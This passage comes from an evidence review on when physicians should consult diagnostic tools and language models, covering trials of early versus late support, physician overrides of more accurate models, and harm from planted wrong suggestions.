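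The gain is harder to interpret because every GP used the tool in the second session, after practising on six patients. The researchers found no statistically significant improvement within sessions and concluded that practice did not explain the result. With so few GPs, this check could have missed a large practice effect. In the first session, the odds of a correct diagnosis rose by an estimated 10% with each successive patient, although the confidence interval included no change. At that rate, practising on six patients would raise the odds by 77%, more than the 41% increase attributed to the tool.

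The tool also changed how GPs kept notes. They entered about 12 coded items per consultation with it and fewer than two without it, and most had previously left their record-keeping until the end. Noting each symptom as it came up may have improved their diagnoses regardless of the list. The list also kept updating throughout the consultation, so this experiment can't isolate the benefit of support at the start.

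### What the list does to a physician's reasoning

In three online experiments published in 2022, the group tried to find out why early lists help. They expected that a list of alternatives would make GPs less certain of their first diagnosis, and that less certain GPs would ask for more information, interpret it more evenly and change their minds more often.

In the first experiment, 194 GPs each assessed two patients, one with a list and one without. In the second, 248 GPs did the same with clearer cases and shorter lists, and could ask for up to seven further pieces of information. The researchers had written these so that they neither supported nor undermined the obvious diagnosis.

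| Measure | Expected effect of the list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty about the first diagnosis (0 to 10) | A larger fall | In the first experiment, a fall of 0.99 with the list and 0.72 without, not a significant difference; no significant effect in the second |
| Information requested | More | About four of the seven items with or without the list |
| Support seen in neutral information (0 to 10) | Less | 0.37 points more with the list, a significant difference in the wrong direction |
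| Changes of diagnosis | More | 50% with the list and 47% without in the first experiment; no significant effect in either |

The GPs' initial certainty mattered much more than the list. Those who were more certain at first requested less information, found more support for their diagnosis in neutral facts, and changed it less often.

The researchers suspected that GPs were looking for their own diagnosis on the list and taking its presence as confirmation. For the third experiment, they recruited new GPs and removed the most likely diagnosis from the list. Among GPs who had started with that diagnosis, the odds of changing it were about twice as high when the list omitted it as when the list included it (odds ratio 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.14 to 4.03), but not clearly higher than among GPs who saw no list. The samples were recruited separately, so differences between the GPs could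 also have contributed.

These experiments do not refute the earlier trials, because they used a different procedure. GPs had to write down a diagnosis and rate their certainty before they saw the list, whereas the early-support groups in the UK and Greece recorded nothing first. The researchers suggest that stating a diagnosis and a level of confidence may have made GPs reluctant to change their minds. The experiments also gave GPs far less information, used only one or two cases per GP, and typically took about 10 minutes, compared with up to three hours in the original trials.

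They are therefore more informative about the clinician-first order than about early support. A physician who writes one diagnosis and then finds it on a long list learns very little, because the list contains nearly every plausible diagnosis. If the physician becomes more confident anyway, committing first has made the list less useful.

The group's analysis of notes from the consultations with actors is more encouraging about early support. Without the tool, GPs recorded mainly observations related to their final diagnosis, but with it they also recorded observations relevant to other diagnoses. However, the tool led them to record more of everything, so they may only have written down thoughts they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

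### A trial that favoured late use

Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021), an independent Canadian team, reached a different conclusion about timing in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*. They randomised 190 medical students, residents and practising physicians to consult Isabel early or late in 16 written cases. Everyone first wrote a differential from the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The early group then consulted Isabel and revised the list before reading the rest of the case and revising the list again. The late group read the rest of the case and revised the list, then consulted Isabel and revised the list again.

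The trial had no other measure of unaided performance on the full case, so the late group's list just before it used Isabel can serve as one. The table gives the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on the list.

| Participants | Full case, before using Isabel (late group) | Final list, Isabel used early | Final list, Isabel used late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 13% | 24% | 26% |
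| Residents | 25% | 27% | 34% |
| Practising physicians | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| All | 21% | 25% | 30% |

Late use was 5 percentage points ahead of early use (95% confidence interval 1 to 8). Early use helped students considerably, but practising physicians who had used Isabel early did no better than those who had not yet used it. In the trial's ISRCTN registration, *Reducing errors made by clinicians when making a diagnosis*, the researchers predicted that early use would bring the largest improvements. In the published paper, their hypothesis is instead that early use would lengthen the differential and late use would make it more accurate, which is much closer to what happened.

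Several differences from the UK trial could explain the conflict. Sibbald's participants received the rest of the case complete, so they could not choose which questions to ask. An early list therefore could not improve the history or examination, where Kostopoulou's group expect much of its benefit. The late group could also give Isabel a fuller description of the patient, so it may have received better suggestions. That group used Isabel for about 189 seconds, compared with 89 seconds for the early group.

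Sibbald and colleagues also note that their participants revised a list, while the British GPs had to replace a diagnosis. Adding a condition to a differential is easy because the physician gives up nothing, and it cannot lower the score on a measure that counts the correct answer anywhere on the list. The late-support GPs seldom replaced their main diagnosis, which would have meant admitting a mistake.

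An earlier study of Isabel shows both the appeal and a possible drawback of adding to a list. Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues (2006), in *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, had clinicians and students record their plans for a case before and after consulting the program. Participants added at least one clinically important diagnosis afterwards in 94 of 751 case episodes (12.5%), and removed none. But in 44 episodes they dropped important tests they had originally planned, which scoring only the differential would not have shown.

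This suggests that a physician who commits first should commit to a differential rather than a single diagnosis. It also shows that writing a differential first is compatible with getting early suggestions. Sibbald's early group wrote their own list and then consulted Isabel, both before reading the case details. In a real consultation, a physician could spend a minute writing down possibilities and then look at a list of others before asking questions. The trials in general practice did not test that sequence.

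### From reminder lists to language models

The lists in the UK trial were unusually good. The researchers entered each patient's background and reason for the visit into DXplain, an established diagnostic program, and two GPs on the team checked that its suggestions suited British general practice. The lists averaged 17 diagnoses and always included the correct one. The Greek trial used the same materials.

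These two trials therefore cannot show whether early support helps physicians resist wrong advice, because every list the GPs saw included the correct diagnosis. About 16 of the 17 suggestions were wrong in the sense that they did not apply to the patient, and some GPs may even have abandoned a correct diagnosis for one of them. The results give only the net effect, so they cannot rule this out. By contrast, Sibbald and colleagues checked only that Isabel's database contained every correct diagnosis, so Isabel could still fail to suggest the right one for a particular patient.

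The case for early support depends heavily on how often the list is right. Suppose that a list containing the correct diagnosis raises accuracy by 6 percentage points, as in the UK trial, and that a list without it lowers accuracy by 20. Early support would then help overall only if the list contained the correct diagnosis more than 77% of the time. If the harm were only 6 points, the threshold would be 50%. The UK and Greek trials provide estimates of the gain from a correct list but not of the harm from an incorrect one.

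A language model's usual answer also differs in form from these lists. For the UK trial's patient with a blood clot in the lung, the early-support list included the clot among other conditions in random order, with no reasons for or against any of them. GPs had to decide for themselves which ones to ask about. The researchers randomized the order because they thought physicians might ignore diagnoses near the bottom. A language model given the same opening facts might put a chest infection first, because it is more common, and explain convincingly why it fits.

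That answer could cause the problem that early support is meant to prevent. An unranked list adds possibilities to the physician's first impression, but a ranked list with supporting arguments may replace that impression with the model's answer. The tool that GPs used with the actors falls between the two. It ranked diagnoses by how common they were and how many recorded symptoms they matched, but did not argue for any of them.

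A physician who pastes a complete case into a chatbot also gets the answer too late for it to affect most of the questions they ask the patient. Trials that compare AI-first with clinician-first on finished vignettes therefore do not test the main argument of Kostopoulou's group.

For the same reasons, late support may work with language models even though it failed in general practice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who had already committed to their answers raised their average score from 75% to 82% after consulting GPT-4. Physicians have little reason to abandon a diagnosis they have just reached when they see only a list of conditions, but they have a much better reason when a critique identifies a finding that the diagnosis fails to explain.

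*Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, an experiment on the timing of AI advice, is also evidence for waiting. Physicians who received the advice after making an initial diagnosis performed best, and those with no AI performed worst. Those who saw the advice alongside the clinical information performed in between, and were less able than the first group to tell correct advice from incorrect. But this condition also differs from early support, which gives the advice before the physician has gathered the clinical information.

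A closer equivalent of the successful trials would be to give a language model only the patient's background and reason for the visit, and ask it for an unranked list of possible conditions without explanations. The physician would then take the history as usual, write a differential based on the full findings, and after that could ask the model for a ranked list with reasons. This would preserve the most plausible benefit of early suggestions, a wider set of questions, and the physician would have a diagnosis to compare with the model's top-ranked one before seeing it. The approach would still depend on the model including the right condition in its first list, and on physicians not treating that list as complete.

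## The case for relying on whichever is more accurate, clinician or model

In the earlier worked example, a model was right in 90% of cases and physicians alone in 75%. Physicians who wrote their own answer before consulting the model were right in 84.75% of cases, and those who consulted it first were right in 89.25%. If they had accepted every answer the model gave, they would have been right in 90%, more often than with either order.

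That comparison suggests a third view, that the order of consultation matters less than whether the clinician or the model is more accurate. On this view, the clinician should have the final word if they are more accurate, but if the model is, a clinician who can overrule it may make the results worse, even after carefully writing a differential first. In the example, changing the order moved accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, while replacing the 60% model with the 90% one raised it by 8.25 points under clinician-first and 17.25 under AI-first.

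### When a veto helps

A physician who overrules a model can replace a wrong answer with the right one or a right answer with a wrong one. The result depends on how often each happens:

**accuracy with a veto = model's accuracy + share of cases with a correct override − share of cases with a mistaken override**

In the clinician-first version of the example, physicians kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where only they were right, or 6% of all cases. They also kept it in half of the cases where only the model was right, or 11.25% of all cases. Their final accuracy was therefore the model's 90%, plus 6 points, minus 11.25 points, or 84.75%.

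Only the model was right in 22.5% of cases, and only the physician was right in 7.5%. To match the model's accuracy, physicians would therefore have to be three times as likely to keep their own diagnosis when only they were right as when only the model was. In the example, they were 1.6 times as likely under clinician-first and 2.5 times as likely under AI-first. Real people may be worse at distinguishing these cases. In the ten datasets that Berger, Analytis and colleagues recombined, people who received AI advice kept 80% of their own correct answers and rejected 66% of the AI's correct answers, a ratio of only 1.2.

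### The 2024 trial of GPT-4

Supporters of this view most often cite a result from the trial by Goh and colleagues, whose cases and 19-point rubric became a model for later work. Fifty physicians, 26 fully qualified and 24 in residency, completed 244 cases. The median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). Physicians with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a better final diagnosis (confidence interval 0.7 to 2.8) and finished each case slightly faster. Chance could explain all three differences.

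The researchers then ran GPT-4 alone three times on each of the six cases, and its median score was 92%. It scored an estimated 16 points higher than physicians without GPT-4. This comparison was exploratory and included only 18 answers from the model, so the interval is wide, from 2 to 30 points. Still, physicians who could use GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone.

Poor prompting could explain this. The research team refined its prompt over several rounds and gave the model each full case with all the questions, whereas the physicians had no training in prompting. Physicians who used chatbots more than once a month gained an estimated 5 points from access to the model and the rest gained none, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that the groups differed. Siden, Kerman and colleagues found that physicians who pasted in the whole case scored no higher than those who typed short queries,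 which counts against this explanation.

Physicians may also have read the right diagnosis in the chatbot's reply and kept their own. They submitted only one set of answers, so their scores can't show how often this happened.

Some of the gap between 76% and 92% may reflect the model's more complete answers rather than better diagnosis. The gap is about three points on the 19-point rubric, and a physician who named the same diseases as GPT-4 but left out the findings against two of them would lose four. A language model fills in every box at length, while a physician with an hour for six cases may not.

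### Later trials

The group's 2025 trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested management decisions, such as what to do about a lung nodule in a patient who may not return for follow-up. Ninety-two physicians each worked through up to five cases, receiving information in stages. Those using GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it scored 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

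In this study the assisted physicians roughly matched the model, so involving a physician does not always lower the model's score. The scoring may have helped the physicians, because graders gave credit for appropriate answers and did not penalise wrong ones. Physicians could add their own ideas to the model's without losing points, which they cannot do when they must choose one diagnosis. The comparison with GPT-4 alone is also imprecise, and the assisted physicians could plausibly have been anywhere from 9 points worse to 7 points better.

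The 2025 trial also bears on the rubric explanation. Longer answers tended to score higher, and when the researchers adjusted for length, GPT-4's benefit fell from 6.5 points to 3.7. This adjustment is imperfect, since an answer may be longer because it contains more good ideas, but the drop suggests that a chatbot improves scores partly by producing more text.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on neglected advice, because clinicians in its AI group answered both before and after seeing the advice. Ninety-seven clinicians, most of them kidney specialists, assessed difficult written cases. Those in the AI group recorded up to three diagnoses, saw GPT-5's suggestion and could then revise their answers. Their final lists included the correct diagnosis 57.5% of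 the time, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

In the AI group, GPT-5 was right in 178 cases where the clinician's first answer was wrong. Clinicians corrected 85 of these answers but not the other 93. Only 69 of the group's first answers were right, so resisting GPT-5 could have preserved at most 69 correct answers, fewer than the 93 they missed by not adopting its answer. Just one of the 69 became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But the 69 seem to include correct answers that GPT-5 agreed with, so the rate of harmful switches when GPT-5 was wrong is probably higher than 1 in 69.

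The AI group's first answers were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for clinicians who had no AI. The two groups had similar backgrounds, so clinicians in the AI group may have put less effort into an answer they knew they could revise. If so, requiring clinicians to answer first doesn't ensure that they will put full effort into that answer.

| Task and model | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with the model | Model alone |
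|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management decisions, GPT-4 (2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, customised GPT-4 (2026) | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on order | 90% |
| Kidney disease, GPT-5 (2026) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The first three rows are rubric scores, and the last is top-3 accuracy. The third row is the trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, which used the same cases as the 2024 trial. Physicians pasted each case into a system with fixed instructions, and the gap between assisted physicians and the model was 5 to 8 points, compared with 16 in the 2024 trial. The smaller gap fits the prompting explanation, but the system also critiqued each diagnosis, which an ordinary chatbot does only on request. The model alone also did better than physicians using it in the study by McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues.

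### Teams of people and AI in other fields

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone, all experiments | +0.64 |
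| Team against the better of the two, all experiments | −0.23 |
| Team against people alone, where AI was better | +0.74 |
| Team against AI alone, where AI was better | −0.54 |
| Team against people alone, where people were better | +0.46 |

Two tasks from one of the underlying studies show this pattern. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. People identified 81% of bird images correctly by themselves and 90% with the AI. When detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time by themselves and 69% with the AI, which was 4 points lower than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the combinations they analysed, the person made the final decision.

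These averages come from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly before physicians began consulting chatbots, and the participants included online workers and students. However, clinical evidence supports the same conclusion. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone.

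Whether a clinician and a model "fail" as a team depends on whether they are compared with the clinician alone or the model alone. Where AI was better than people, they improved substantially with its help but still did worse than the AI alone. A physician who will see the patient regardless should care about the improvement. The shortfall matters to a health system that could let the model decide. Adam Rodman and Laura Zwaan, who study diagnostic reasoning, prefer that researchers ask whether a clinician and a model together do better than human reasoning alone, according to *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*.

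The shortfall may also be partly due to how researchers run these experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that reported the 106 experiments. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case, and a typical participant did about 30 cases in one session with no practice. Teams did slightly better than the better partner alone in conditions with feedback (*g* = 0.12) and slightly worse in those without (*g* = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no experiment randomised feedback. The explanation is still plausible, because people can't learn when to overrule an AI if they never find out who was right. Physicians often lack this feedback too, because the true diagnosis may emerge months later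 in another clinic, or never.

### The argument for letting the model decide

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, the bioethicist and former White House health adviser Ezekiel Emanuel and three colleagues argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking a history, forming a differential diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. Once AI is consistently better alone at such a task, they contend, a physician who oversees it is likely to make its performance worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical workflows by 2030.

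The essay argues that oversight would backfire because of algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies found this aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. The essay also cites deskilling, though the colonoscopy evidence for it is mixed. Its other argument comes from chess, where teams of people and computers once beat computers alone, but by 2017 the best computers beat the best teams. Chess is an imperfect guide to diagnosis because both players see the whole board.

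Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they also dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is a fair point about accuracy, but their main clinical evidence that physicians make AI less accurate is the 2024 trial, which also used an older model. With newer models, the gap between AI alone and physicians using AI might widen if physicians keep rejecting half of the correct suggestions, or narrow if they learn to trust the models more. Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

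John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). His question is reasonable as one about what patients want, but it doesn't address the claim that oversight lowers accuracy.

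Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, gives a more substantial reply in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Hospitals have spent decades measuring steps in care that should improve health, and some of those measures improved without any benefit to patients. Ranji warns that AI research could repeat the mistake, because most of the essay's evidence concerns such steps, often with simulated patients. His objection also applies to trials in which AI helps physicians. It gives us reason to doubt that higher diagnostic scores mean healthier patients, but no reason to think that letting physicians overrule the AI improves patients' health.

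### How accurate current models are

The trials that compared consulting the model before and after making one's own diagnosis mostly used GPT-4 or models of similar age. Because this view depends on whether the clinician or the model is more accurate, newer results could change the advice that follows from it. A table that accompanies *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary in Nature Medicine, lists several of these newer results.

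Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers. On case vignettes, o1 scored 97% on diagnostic reasoning and 89% on management, while physicians scored 74% and 34%. On 76 real emergency cases, with the information available at triage, o1 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis 67.1% of the time, compared with 55.3% for physicians. The gap was smaller on the real cases, so the vignette scores may overstate the model's advantage in practice.

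In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in August 2026 on 150 invented primary-care cases in Polish. They gave each model a one-line instruction to act as a doctor. Eight physicians had each assessed 30 cases in May.

| | Main diagnosis correct | Main diagnosis correct or a reasonable alternative |
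|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 78.7% |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 85.0% |

All four models beat the physicians on the strict measure. On the lenient measure, which also accepts diagnoses from each case's list of reasonable alternatives, the physicians beat two of the models. The ranking can therefore depend on whether reasonable alternatives count. In primary care they sometimes should, if they lead to the same tests as the correct diagnosis.

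The study has several weaknesses as a comparison between physicians and models. The physicians worked without references or colleagues in a single session of about six hours. Different reviewers graded the physicians and the general-purpose models, and they could see whose answers they were grading. The study also came from the vendor of Doctorina, a medical AI product that scored 82.0% on the strict measure. The vendor therefore has a motive to make physicians look bad, though it has less reason to make rival models look good.

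### What a vignette leaves out

The usual objection to these comparisons is that a vignette supplies information a clinician would normally have to find. Everett and colleagues raised this objection about their own trial. Goh and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation and say that their results do not justify diagnosis without a physician. Bentegeac and colleagues caution that their vignettes are organised around a single diagnosis. They also cite a review of clinical studies in which language models outperformed people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

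Researchers have begun to answer the objection by making the model ask for the information it needs. In the study by Nkansah and colleagues, both physicians and models began with a complaint of one or two sentences and had to question a simulated patient, played by another language model. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Microsoft researchers built a harder benchmark from 304 difficult cases in the New England Journal of Medicine. The physician or AI starts with a short summary, and a "gatekeeper" model reveals a finding only when asked. The benchmark also adds up the cost of visits and tests, so ordering everything is a poor strategy.

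Microsoft's system, which simulates a panel of physicians discussing a case, initially solved about four times as many of these cases as physicians did, at roughly 19% lower cost. The physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (October 2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) gives its accuracy as 83%.

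These results weaken but don't refute the claim that models succeed only because someone else has gathered the facts. A simulated patient answers truthfully, in writing and from a fixed set of facts, while a real patient may forget a medicine, play down their drinking or look much sicker than they say they feel.

Vignette trials may underestimate the value of letting physicians override a model. In these trials, the physician and the model have exactly the same information, so any disagreement comes from how they interpret it. A physician who consults a chatbot in a clinic has also seen the patient and has typed in only part of what they know. An override based on information the model never received may be much more reliable than the overrides in these trials, although the physician could also give the model that information and ask again.

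### Choosing by task

A health system could decide whether the clinician or the model has the final word on each kind of task, based on which is more accurate and how far their errors overlap. The overlap matters because it determines how many of the model's errors the clinician could correct. If the model is right in 90% of cases, the clinician is right in 75%, and their errors are independent, then the clinician alone is right in 7.5% of cases. Siding with whichever is right every time they disagree would raise accuracy to 97.5%. If the model is right whenever the clinician is, the clinician cannot improve accuracy by overruling it.

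The available data fall between these extremes. In the vignettes that Zöller, Berger and colleagues analysed, the best model listed the correct diagnosis in about 66% of cases. Someone who always chose correctly when the model and a physician disagreed would have raised that to about 76%. The newer Polish study suggests that physicians can correct the model less often on the hardest cases. All five AI systems, including Doctorina, chose the wrong main diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those every physician who saw the case was wrong too. Other models were a useful check, however, since at least one of the four general-purpose models was right in 19 of the 27 cases that Doctorina got wrong.

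A hospital assigning tasks this way would need to know how accurate its own physicians and model are on each kind of case, which is hard to measure. If the model is right 80% of the time and the physicians 70%, a comparison on 100 cases has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so it could easily miss the difference. Each new model would require another comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided parts of a task between people and AI in advance, and the average gain across the three was not statistically significant.

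Measuring overlap also requires physicians to write their answers before they see the model's. Those answers would be useful even where the model is clearly more accurate, because a hospital could treat a disagreement as a reason for another test or a second opinion, without automatically accepting the physician's diagnosis.

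## How much wrong suggestions lower physicians' accuracy

Writing a differential first can protect physicians only if wrong suggestions would otherwise mislead them. A good model makes few mistakes on a small set of cases, so researchers measuring the harm usually plant errors in its advice or pick cases it got wrong.

### A trial with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors in advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The preprint was later published in *NEJM AI*. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, ordinary references, or both. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registry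 entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from, using a rubric much like that of Goh and colleagues.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
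|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The adjusted differences are larger than the unadjusted ones (11.6 and 14.4 points), so the size of the effect depends somewhat on the statistical model. Every participant had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and evaluating their output, but the training evidently did not fully protect them from the errors.

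These averages understate what happened on the flawed cases, because the group that received errors also had three cases with sound advice:

**average gap = (share of flawed cases × gap on flawed cases) + (share of sound cases × gap on sound cases)**

If the two groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, the whole 14-point gap came from the half with flawed advice, where the gap was about 28 points. For the top diagnosis, it was about 37 points. Doubling the unadjusted differences instead gives 23 and 29 points. The true figures could be even lower if physicians who caught an error also began to distrust the sound advice, because some of the average gap would then come from the sound cases.

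NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model's recommendations. If the other 30% were unaffected, a 28-point gap across all participants implies a gap of about 40 points among those who consulted them. This estimate is rough, because physicians who chose to consult the model may have been the ones who found the cases hardest.

### What the gap leaves out

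The trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without AI, so the difference it measured combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. Suppose that physicians name the right diagnosis 90% of the time with right advice and 54% with wrong advice. If their accuracy without AI would have been 60%, wrong advice lowered it by 6 percentage points, and the other 30 points of the difference are the benefit that right advice would have given. If it would have been 85%, wrong advice lowered it by 31 points.

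An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gives a rough idea of how physicians perform without a model. In it, 58 physicians with training in language models worked on up to six vignettes, also in 75 minutes. They scored 42.6% with conventional resources and 71.4% when they could also use a model. Qazi and colleagues' participants scored far higher with three corrupted recommendations than the earlier trial's physicians did without a model. The comparison is unreliable, because participants with error-free advice also scored 13.5 points higher than the earlier trial's model users, which suggests that the cases, participants or grading differed. But it gives some reason to doubt that the planted errors left physicians worse off overall than they would have been without AI.

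The suggestions contained errors in half the cases, which is also more than a physician would expect from a good model. The experiment is better for estimating the effect of one wrong suggestion than for estimating how much accuracy a hospital would lose. It used written cases, although *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also reports a sign of overreliance during simulated visits.

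Qazi and colleagues did not vary when physicians gave their own answer. Physicians in both groups could choose whether and when to consult the model. The results show that wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, but they don't show whether writing a differential first would have prevented this.

### The dispute over automation bias

Qazi and colleagues call their result automation bias. In their preregistration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), they planned to treat a larger gap between the groups as a sign of stronger bias. Zwaan and Rodman, with Taro Shimizu of Dokkyo Medical University, object to the term. They argue that inaccurate information ordinarily has this effect, including when it comes from a colleague.

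They have a point, because a lower score doesn't show that physicians failed to check. In the earlier example with the 90% model, when either the physician or the model was right, but not both, it was the model three times out of four. A physician with no other way to tell which is right should side with the model, and will be wrong whenever the model is wrong. Their accuracy on cases with wrong suggestions would fall steeply even though they had weighed the advice sensibly.

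Physicians who followed a wrong suggestion may still have checked it carefully, because a subtle error can be convincing even after a check. The best argument that they didn't look hard enough is that the errors were supposed to be ones trained doctors could identify. But the study had no unaided group, so nobody knows how many participants could have solved those cases on their own.

The remedy depends on which side of this dispute is right. Warning physicians about AI might help if they defer to machines in particular. But if they defer to any plausible suggestion, that warning is too narrow, and forming their own view first would be as useful before reading a colleague's referral letter as before reading a chatbot's answer.

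### The same advice under two labels

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) came closest to testing the objection directly. The researchers recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine from hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each participant saw eight chest X-rays, each with a short case description and diagnostic advice. The advice was accurate for six X-rays and inaccurate for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

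Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI made no significant difference to their accuracy or to the harm done by inaccurate advice. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they still relied on it. A physician's stated scepticism about AI may therefore be a poor predictor of how well they will resist its mistakes.

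Among radiologists, 28% got both of their cases with inaccurate advice wrong and 28% got both right, compared with 42% and 17% of the other physicians. Some of those who got both wrong would probably have done so without the advice, because some of the X-rays were hard, but the study had no group without advice to show how many.

These results support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu on the effect of the source, but they concern only the label, because the "AI" and "human" advice had the same text. A language model, however, can produce a long and confident argument for a wrong diagnosis. Sánchez considers it plausible that such fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. Even if a model's wrong suggestions were only as persuasive as a colleague's, models could do more harm in total because a physician can consult one about every patient.

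### Wrong diagnoses from colleagues

The label experiment does not show how much damage a colleague's mistake does compared with no suggestion. Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, measured this with a simulated emergency patient, a mannequin voiced by an experienced physician in another room. The patient was having a heart attack. He told every participant that he had phoned his family physician about chest pain and breathlessness and been sent to hospital. In the control version, the family physician had called it only a medical emergency. In another version, the family physician had wrongly suspected a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs).

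Among fourth-year medical students, 48 of 52 in the control group recognised the heart attack, compared with 14 of 52 who had heard the wrong diagnosis. Among qualified physicians, the figures were 20 of 21 and 15 of 23. Participants who had heard the wrong diagnosis had an extra minute to examine the patient but asked about as many questions as the control group.

The suggestion also changed what the physicians did. Those who had heard about an embolism more often ordered a blood test for clots (52% against 17%) and examined the patient's legs (35% against 5%). They were less likely to give nitroglycerin, a drug for heart-related chest pain (21% against 76%). People who favour the clinician-first order worry about this kind of harm, but here it came from one remark by a patient, not from an AI. However, 21 of the 23 physicians either named the heart attack or ordered an electrocardiogram,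 which would probably have revealed it. The researchers stopped the physician part of the trial early because the difference was already large, and trials that stop for that reason tend to overestimate effects.

Two Dutch experiments suggest that rejecting a wrong diagnosis is harder than accepting a right one. *Accepting Diagnostic Suggestions by Residents* (van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012) found this among 24 residents, although they had equal experience with the diagnoses in both kinds of case. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, 38 residents evaluated suggested diagnoses for eight written cases. Half saw four correct suggestions followed by four incorrect ones, and half saw the incorrect ones first. The researchers expected residents to accept more incorrect suggestions after a run of correct ones, but the order made no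 significant difference. Four correct suggestions may be too few to build much trust, and a physician who has used a model for months will have seen many more.

### When a wrong suggestion did no measurable harm

A wrong suggestion does not always reduce accuracy. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) tested this with medical interns in Rotterdam in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*. Each intern read six invented GP referral letters: two with no suggested diagnosis, two with a correct one and two with an incorrect one. The incorrect diagnoses were plausible, such as appendicitis for a patient with a twisted ovary.

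The 39 interns in the analysis scored 46% with no suggestion, 57% with a correct one and 51% with an incorrect one. None of these differences was statistically significant. The interns listed slightly fewer diagnoses when they had a suggestion, averaging 1.52 with a correct one and 1.42 with an incorrect one, compared with 1.85 without one.

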